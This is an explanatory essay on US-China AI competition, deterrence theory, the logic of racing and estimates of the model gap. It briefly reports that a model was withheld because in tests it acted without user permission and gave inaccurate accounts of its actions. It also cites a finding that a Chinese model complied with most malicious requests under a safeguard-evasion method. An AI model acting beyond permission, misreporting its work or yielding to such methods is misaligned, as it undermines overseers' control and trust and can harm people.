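# Does falling behind in AI create military or geopolitical risk, and is there a deterrence logic for generative AI?

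## What do "falling behind in AI" and "deterrence" mean?

Governments and AI companies increasingly treat progress in artificial intelligence as a contest between countries, above all the United States and China. A common argument holds that a country must build very capable AI because its rivals will do so regardless. Without comparable systems, the argument goes, it would be open to attack or coercion, and nothing like the nuclear deterrence of the Cold War would protect it. The strength of this argument depends a good deal on which kind of AI the speaker means, what the country would be behind in, and what deterrence needs to work.

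### The kinds of AI, and which of them exist

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or actions. Most are large language models, which learn patterns from enormous quantities of text, or agents, which are language models connected to other software so that they can carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Building a leading system takes a great deal of compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

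Training a model produces its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Some developers keep these private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, creating open-weight models that anyone can run or modify. A competitor can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a shortcut called distillation. Open-weight models and distillation both matter when judging who is behind, because they let a follower gain abilities it did not develop itself.

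A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, so a model can lose that status without changing, as better ones appear. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a voluntary American framework from June 2026 in which the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as frontier models.

Generative AI and frontier models exist, but whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists depends on the definition. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues require this for all or almost all cognitive tasks, and in February 2026 they still called such a system hypothetical. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

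In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release of the model GPT-6 Astra the start of the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own connecting software and 62.7 per cent with the neutral standard version. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the benchmark's organisers do not regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

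Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), a Spanish-language opinion piece, usefully explains the disagreement over whether human-level AI (AGI) has arrived. People who think it has usually mean AI that performs well-specified tasks while a person checks the work, whereas people who deny it usually mean AI that an employer could leave to work unsupervised. AGI is arguably here by the first definition. It was not here by the second in September 2026, when OpenAI held back the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and did not always report accurately what it had done.

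Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would be far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that many leaders of frontier AI laboratories think it could come within three to five years if models keep improving with scale. He also reports that other researchers doubt this.

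The word "superintelligence" has recently acquired a second, misleading use. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order takes its definition from existing law, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which seems to include ordinary spam filters. An American official who talks about a lead in Super Intelligence may therefore mean chatbots, while a strategist who uses the word probably means a machine that nobody has built.

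### Ways of being behind

The simplest measure of an AI lead is how many months the follower needs to match the leader's current models. By this measure, which covers only model quality, China is some months behind the United States. A country can also be behind in compute, adoption, or military use. The size of the gap can differ across these areas, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another.

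Segal's figures are too old to describe the present, but they illustrate how the size of the gap depends on what is measured. In 2024 American organisations produced forty notable models and Chinese ones fifteen, a ratio of less than three to one. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the large groups of linked chips on which developers train models, and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Neither country led on every measure of talent. The United States attracted the most talented researchers, while China trained close to half of the world's top tier.

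Countries rank differently again on adoption. In some, more than half the population uses AI, while Bengio and colleagues estimate that the share probably remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A country with no frontier laboratory can still rank high, because its firms can buy access to foreign models or download open-weight ones. The governments of what Segal calls middle AI powers, including India, Japan and South Korea, hope that diffusion, the spread of a technology into wide practical use, will matter at least as much as invention.

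Their hope has a respectable basis in economics. Economists use the term general-purpose technology for a technology, such as electricity, that improves many other activities and is not itself a weapon. ("General-purpose AI", the term Bengio and colleagues prefer, has a narrower meaning: a model that can do many kinds of task.) If AI is a general-purpose technology, much of the benefit goes to whoever reorganises factories, hospitals and armies around it. Segal also gives the reason for doubt, which is that if advanced models can speed up the development of their successors, the gap between the AI powers and everyone else could widen until the middle powers can never close it.

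Military use is a separate matter, since a good model does nothing for an army that cannot use it or is not allowed to. In late 2025 and early 2026 the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. It designated the company a supply-chain risk even while American forces were relying on Anthropic's model Claude in operations in Iran. China has spent a decade on a policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to speed the flow of technologies such as AI from civilian firms to the armed forces. These facts show that a ranking of models is not enough to judge which military uses AI better, though they do not show which one does.

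All of these measures are relative, describing how far one country trails another. Some dangers depend instead on absolute capability, meaning what a rival's AI can do regardless of who leads. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. A better model in another country does little to reduce that danger. The gap matters much more when one side's software looks for security flaws and the other's repairs them. A follower that stays twelve months behind still gains, each year, everything the leader gained the year before, so it may cross a threshold that makes it dangerous without narrowing the gap.

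The same disagreement arose over the hydrogen bomb. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recalls that opponents of a crash American programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. Both camps accepted that the United States might fall behind, but they disagreed about whether that would be dangerous.

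### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by shaping what they expect to gain or lose from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gain, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) says that denial in a conventional war requires enough lethal force at or near the likely point of attack to make the attacker's victory impossible or at least difficult, and that the attacker must know this. It contrasts this with a "tripwire", a small force placed in harm's way to trigger retaliation. A tripwire is a form of deterrence by punishment, even when it is stationed in the same place as a denial force would be.

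The basic condition fits on one line. An attacker holds back when

p × C > B

where p is the probability of retaliation, C is what retaliation would cost the attacker, and B is the expected gain, meaning the value of success multiplied by the chance of success.

Suppose a government is considering a cyberattack to shut down a neighbour's ports. Using invented numbers in arbitrary units, success would be worth 100 to the government, and it gives the attack a 60 per cent chance of working, so B is 60. Retaliation would do it 200 units of harm, but it puts the chance of retaliation at only 25 per cent, so p × C is 50. Since 50 is less than 60, the government attacks.

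The neighbour can respond by punishment or by denial. If it convinces the attacker that the chance of retaliation is 40 per cent, p × C rises to 80 and the attack no longer pays. If it instead hardens the ports until the chance of success falls to 30 per cent, B drops to 30. That is below the original p × C of 50, so the attacker holds back even though the threat of retaliation has not changed. But if the attacker thinks he can hide his identity and so puts the chance of retaliation at 10 per cent, p × C falls to 20 and attacking even the hardened ports pays.

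Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, similarly distinguishes denial from punishment. Denial raises the chance of repelling an aggressor by disrupting his forces, while punishment raises his costs by damaging what his civilians value. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* observes that the two overlap in practice. A defence that destroys half of an invading army both lowers the invader's odds of success and punishes the attempt.

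Every quantity in the condition is the attacker's own estimate, so even a powerful threat has no effect if he does not believe it. The condition also assumes that he loses nothing by holding back, but a government that expects its neighbour to become too strong to attack in a few years may see waiting as a loss. If that loss is 40 in the port example, the attacker compares 80 with 60 + 40 and attacks, despite a threat that would otherwise have stopped him. An attack made for this reason is called a preventive attack.

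### Mutually assured destruction and the security dilemma

Nuclear weapons make C so large that even a small p can be enough to deter. If retaliation would do the attacker 10,000 units of damage, on the scale of the port example, a 1 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of 100, well above his expected gain of 60. The defender must make sure it can still retaliate after a surprise attack. This second-strike capability requires nuclear forces that can survive an attack and strike back, such as missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find. When both sides have it, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition called mutually assured destruction (MAD).

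Jervis argues that when both sides can protect their retaliatory forces, both can be secure at once and neither gains by striking first in a crisis. Neither has to match everything the other buys, because protecting a retaliatory force costs far less than trying to destroy it.

MAD depends on both sides staying vulnerable, which runs against ordinary ideas of defence. If one side could shield its cities from missiles, or destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they were used (a counterforce strike), its population would no longer be exposed to retaliation, and it could use threats to change the political order in its favour. Jervis therefore counts city defences as offensive weapons, and says one reason for the 1970s agreements limiting missile defence was to prevent such a breakout. Under MAD, a country can have far fewer warheads than its rival and remain safe, as long as it can still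 retaliate after being attacked. Jervis records the objections that third parties may read a smaller arsenal as weakness, and that a superior power might fight a slow war of limited nuclear strikes. He finds the idea of a controllable nuclear war implausible.

Outside this special case, much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, whether or not it means them any harm. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened every state with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Generative AI seems to make that distinction difficult. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them, and an outside observer who sees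 only the data centre learns little about which use is intended.

### Three questions about deterrence and AI

People arguing about AI and deterrence often conflate three questions. The questions concern different acts, technologies and terms of the condition p × C > B, so an answer to one does not apply to the others.

Can states deter AI-enabled attacks, most obviously cyberattacks? The tools for these attacks already exist. The answer depends largely on p, because retaliation requires knowing whom to punish, and on how far defenders can use the same tools to make attacks fail.

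An AI lead could undo nuclear deterrence by making the victim's retaliatory forces unable to survive an attack, which would shrink C. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones might keep continuous watch on mobile missile launchers, or how algorithms might track submarines by combining signals from sensors in sea passages such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Such algorithms perform one specific task, so building them doesn't require AGI, and having the leading chatbot may matter little. A state could feel pressure to use its weapons first if it merely lost confidence in its ability to retaliate. No one can yet test these fears against evidence because militaries are at too early a stage in bringing AI into nuclear systems.

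Deterring a state from building superintelligence would mean preventing a research project on that state's own territory, involving a technology that is still hypothetical. The fear is that superintelligence would give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states sabotage any project that seeks such an advantage. Strictly speaking, a threat meant to halt work already under way is compellence, which means making an opponent stop or undo something, and Jervis allows that this may be harder than deterrence. As in the port example, waiting also carries a risk, so a government that believes its rival is close to a decisive advantage has a reason to attack early.

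## Why do people say a rival's AI justifies building it at home?

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence could try to sabotage the project or build superintelligence first. American politicians of both parties prefer to build, and they reason the same way about today's AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

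1. Rivals will build advanced AI whatever we do.
2. Advanced AI will shift the balance of power between states.
3. A rival's lead would be hard to reverse.
4. If we held back, our rivals would not.
5. So we must build advanced AI, and build it first.

Taken literally, the claim that rivals will build AI no matter what we do implies that they would not match our restraint. Anyone can check that China has AI projects, but the prediction that it would continue them under an agreement to stop, with inspectors, is much less certain.

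*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the argument that a rival's AI justifies building it at home, but presents it fairly, as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, but if both do, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table gives our payoff first and the rival's second, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

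| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **We race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, racing gives us 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing gives us 2 instead of 0. Racing is better in both cases, so both sides race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

The fear of falling behind corresponds to the gain from 0 to 2 when a country races against a rival that races, and the attraction of winning alone to the gain from 3 to 4 when it races against a rival that holds back. If winning alone is worth only 2.5, because a country in a hurry may lose control of what it builds, then its best reply is to do whatever its rival does. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3q and racing is worth 2.5q + 2(1 − q), so holding back is better only when q is above 0.8. A government would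 therefore need to be very confident that its rival would hold back before it stopped racing. It would also have a reason to invest in whatever raises that confidence, which it would not have in the original game, where racing is better whatever the rival does.

### Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and Bessent

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", a prediction that looks less bold now. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him at length as a leading example of the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others.

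His reasoning starts with AI that can do AI research. He expected progress to then speed up so sharply that a lead of a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The leader would use that advantage to develop superhuman hacking, billions of drones and much better missile defence, and armies without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years. He wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake in this race, and he thought China could compete seriously in it.

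The faster AI improves, the more capability a given lead in time provides. If capability doubles every T months, a country that is L months ahead has 2^(L/T) times its follower's capability. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if the doubling time is a year, 4 times as capable if AI research by AI cuts the doubling time to three months, and 64 times as capable if it falls to one month. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on very fast growth, and on capability converting into military power at roughly the same rate.

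Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) is the fullest recent statement of this argument. It describes two possible futures. In one, the American government tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese firms from distilling American models and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American labs already sell. In the other, the government leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and military. Anthropic thus treats even a near tie as a bad outcome, which is a stronger claim than saying that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

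Anthropic gives several reasons, one of which is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and arrest other people, and Anthropic expects powerful AI to remove that limit. The concern is serious, but it is about absolute capability, because a police ministry needs only a model good enough to monitor its own citizens. An American lead protects those citizens only if it comes from slowing China down, and even then it mostly delays the harm. The concern therefore supports chip controls much better than it supports building faster at home.

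Anthropic also expects new AI abilities in autonomous targeting or finding software flaws to be deployed within weeks, so whoever has the better model would have the better weapon almost at once. It argues that a close race makes AI less safe, because firms feel pressure to skip tests and governments fear that regulation will make them lose. It cites figures showing that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations in 2025. It also cites a finding by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models.

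These figures are a reason to prefer that American laboratories lead, but they do not show that a lead would make those laboratories careful. In Anthropic's good scenario, a few American companies share the frontier, and they would still compete for customers. A lead of 12 to 24 months creates room for caution, but someone has to decide to use it that way.

The company's last reason is that it thinks talks with China on AI safety will go best when the American advantage is large. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said much the same in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he attributed China's interest in discussing guardrails to the American lead. That is one negotiator's interpretation of the other side's motives, and China might equally have agreed to talk because it fears the same accidents.

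The argument's most quoted sentence also comes from Bessent, who told a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September 2026, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." If China pulled away on AI, he added, "nothing else would matter", and he indicated that the large American defence budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, a Bloomberg report, suggests that he was addressing Americans who object to new data centres near their homes. NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI* quotes his case for building: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

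Five months earlier, the Miami Herald reported, Bessent had put the American lead at three to six months. Nobody concluded that there was no day after tomorrow for China, so trailing by that much presumably would not be fatal for America either. His words "pull away" suggest that he had a larger and growing gap in mind, so his remark assumes that leads grow and cannot be reversed, and he offered no evidence for that.

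### Not stopping, leading and dominating

Advocates often treat three conclusions as one: that a country should not stop developing AI on its own, that it should keep a lead, and that it should seek dominance. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee, Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, asks for as large a lead as possible and also for measures to "maintain and extend American dominance in AI". He also condemns the Chinese Communist Party for seeking dominance. The three conclusions need different premises, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

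The strongest argument is the one against stopping alone. It assumes only that rivals are building AI, that AI matters to power, and that rivals would not follow if one country stopped, so it holds whether or not leads last. Even committed critics of the race accept it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need AI for cyber defence, for countering drones and for their economies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

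People who draw this conclusion often think it justifies more than it does. A country that does not stop can still test models before release, make developers liable for harm, or slow down somewhat. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson say they think an American lead is worth having, but they object to using it as a reason not to weigh costs and benefits, as governments do for prescription drugs or toxic chemicals.

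Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, asks what a country should keep a lead in, by how much, and for how long. He calls the usual case for keeping a lead an incomplete link chain, a term from competitive debating. Since a country can lead in models and trail in adoption, he focuses on differences that change what one side can do to the other. If Chinese systems could attack American infrastructure and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, that would be a serious advantage, regardless of the rankings. Paul Triolo similarly complained in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American policy came to rest on the fear that China would use AGI to gain "unspecified advantages".

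Arbel and Tokson give the most concrete evidence on how long a lead lasts. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed every competitor that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. American stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light have stayed ahead for decades, because they depend on enormous capital investment and on manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper. By that reasoning, a lead in chips should outlast a lead in models, which fits Chhabra's view that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most important factor Washington controls.

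AI that improves itself could change this, as Aschenbrenner expects. Arbel and Tokson reply that technological development usually brings diminishing returns, that electricity and industrial capacity will become the bottleneck, and that followers will catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. But if both sides grow exponentially at the same rate, the follower stays the same number of months behind while the gap in capability widens. Their case therefore depends on the bottlenecks, which are plausible but unproven.

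The case for dominance holds only if leads are irreversible, AI converts into overwhelming military power, the winning country keeps control of its own systems, and rivals don't respond in the meantime. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI development has no finish line like the Moon landing. The only lasting way to win would be to disable the competitor for good, by conquest, by destroying its ability to do AI research, or by threatening annihilation. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line.

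Aschenbrenner imagined the AI race ending in a deal. Once America was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the technology's peaceful benefits, and they would accept rules against the spread of superintelligence. The deal works only if America's rivals believe the promise, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage has no need to keep it.

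Bauschard doubts that rivals would wait so long. He argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it had little time left to act, and he cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Victor Gao, a Chinese commentator at the Centre for China and Globalisation, told an interviewer that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and that this is why it is committed to AI leadership, NDTV Profit reports. If Americans seek dominance because they expect China to build AI, they give China a reason to build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that at most one party could win such a race, and nothing guarantees that it would be the United States.

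Bauschard's sharpest objection is that the same people who warn that very capable AI might escape its makers tend to assume, when discussing China, that it will obey whichever government owns it. Amadori and colleagues find that this assumption separates people who think AI will give its owner dominance from people who think superintelligence will end in human extinction. Both groups expect enormously powerful systems soon, but they disagree about whether the owners can control them. The more powerful the AI that dominance requires, the more the argument for building it depends on solving the problem of control, which nobody has yet done.

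### Is the other side running?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, disputes the premise that rivals will build whatever we do. In his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction, since a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argued that China was pursuing the spread of AI through its economy and showed no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. They wrote that the race to AGI was real, but that it was between American companies. Kyle Chan, a scholar of Chinese technology, told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that China is running several different AI races and focusing more on efficiency than on AGI.

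The lack of a Chinese state project to build AGI doesn't show that China isn't pursuing it. American laboratories pursued AGI for years without a state project, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want AGI too. Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will at some point become capable enough for the leader to hold its advantage indefinitely. But he objects that, in the meantime, the story of a race encourages corner-cutting and may create the rival it describes.

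The claim that China will build the same AI whatever America does is false if Chinese policy responds to American policy. Such a response would be another case of the security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson describe each round of investment as fresh evidence to the other side that the competition is real. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, the historian of war Lawrence Freedman shows that domestic pressure can lock states into such competitions as firmly as any foreign threat. Direct evidence on China is thin. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a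 single anecdote, but it is the kind of effect the theory predicts.

### Who promoted the race story

Sacks's anecdote comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of how companies have used the argument. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

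People later used the argument mainly against regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests on powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, see the same pattern going back to the mid-2010s. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a threat.

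None of this refutes the argument. People who sell umbrellas are sometimes right about the rain. Commercial interest is a reason to ask what evidence a claim rests on, and the answers vary. Altman's 2017 claim was about a fact, and it evidently did not survive the officials' scrutiny. Anthropic's claim that a shortage of chips holds Chinese laboratories back also serves its maker, since it supports restrictions on the company's Chinese competitors. It has better support, because executives at those laboratories have made the same complaint. (They would like to buy American chips, so they have their own reason to make it.)

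Commercial interest also cannot settle the matter, because companies appeal to competition with China to support opposing policies that suit their own businesses. Anthropic wants Washington to keep advanced chips from China so that America stays ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

The critics also have connections. The Transformer article discloses that the publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links with Anthropic and financed some of the think tanks behind the export controls. The article also draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two should not count as independent sources.

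### Three cases from the last century

The argument is older than AI, and the history of the atomic bomb offers some tests of its premises. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Starting an American programme was sensible given what anyone knew then. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a weapon would not be ready in time for the war, and the scientists who continued the work never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In late 1944 Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg that showed how little Germany had done. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. Almost everybody else stayed, and the United States tested its first weapon two months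 after Germany surrendered.

Fear of a rival justified starting the project, but it continued after that reason had gone, and good intelligence changed very little. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past. It recommends that any government AGI project spend heavily on finding out what China is doing, for example by tracking data centres' electricity use. That would help only if the project's leaders were willing to slow down based on what they learned.

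The bomb is also a test of the premise that a lead is hard to reverse. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, twice the longest lead in Anthropic's good scenario. In that time it neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor deterred it from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely followed an American design that the spy Klaus Fuchs had handed over. Aschenbrenner would answer that a superintelligence, unlike a small stock of early bombs, would keep improving during those four years.

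The missile gap is a clearer case of error. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American analysts forecast that it would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev's boasting encouraged them, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to cut the official estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was about four, and the United States had more. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American build-up was probably one of several reasons for this.

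Satellites could count missile launchers, and they can also find data centres. Anyone can test a model that a Chinese company has released, but a laboratory's unreleased models are harder to assess, so governments could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence for the claim that rivals do not match restraint. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek,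 a senior scientist in the programme who moved to America that year, recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too.

Yet the United States lost little by keeping its word. American anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax, Washington could already threaten nuclear retaliation, and weaponised germs have no economic use. It is not obvious that a country without advanced AI could rely on another deterrent, and it would also give up AI's uses in medicine, industry and cyber defence. The case against stopping unilaterally is therefore stronger for AI than it was for biological weapons.

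## How far behind the United States is China, and are both after the same thing?

The case for keeping a lead assumes that the United States has one and that China wants to take it. Estimates of the lead published in 2026 range from almost nothing to ten months. Most come from tests of the same few models, and they differ because the testers chose different questions and ways of converting the answers into months.

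### Counting the months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. China's lag is roughly the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that set a new high was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The average has barely changed since, and *China's AI runs on American chips*, a December 2026 essay from 80,000 Hours, puts it at six and a half months.

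In spring 2026, tests by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows its method, applied to an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the model to its own servers, and it tested American models with their outer safety filters switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores.

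CAISI then used item response theory, a technique from exam design that rates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of models on one scale. A 400-point difference in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91 per cent of the time. On this scale GLM-5.2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks alone it was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

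An average like this hides how much the gap varies from test to test. On one set of school competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98 per cent and Anthropic's far stronger Mythos Preview scored 95 per cent. Both scores are close to the maximum, so the test barely distinguishes the two models. On a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 passed 42 per cent of the hidden checks and Mythos Preview passed 80 per cent.

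### Why Stanford found almost no gap

The Stanford AI Index 2026, an annual survey, concluded in April that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Its main evidence was Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* puts the best American model's rating at 1,503 and the best Chinese model's at 1,464 in March 2026, a difference of 2.7 per cent.

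That percentage means very little, because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the difference to 1.6 per cent without changing a single vote. The 39 points are more informative. Under the standard formula for such ratings, the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

People would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. This is good evidence that the two are nearly interchangeable for ordinary conversation, where both usually give a satisfactory answer, but weak evidence about how they compare on hard tasks.

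The same caution applies to an October 2026 estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at a record low of 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The estimate came after a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that only three of the top 15 models on that benchmark were Chinese.

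Three weeks later the testing firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60 per cent of the weight fell on private questions or hidden answers. It also gave more weight to practical tasks for agents. The new scoring widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, even though no model had become worse.

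Private test questions matter because developers can train on public ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models trailing by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories train their models to do well on the tests, possibly without meaning to. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues in *GLM-5.3* that this is common across the industry and that many companies buy training data for benchmarks on which they trail. If so, public scores overstate the abilities of models across the industry, and Ihle's results suggest that they overstate those of Chinese models more.

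It is harder to judge whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in May CAISI thought it was widening, while Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding steady. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

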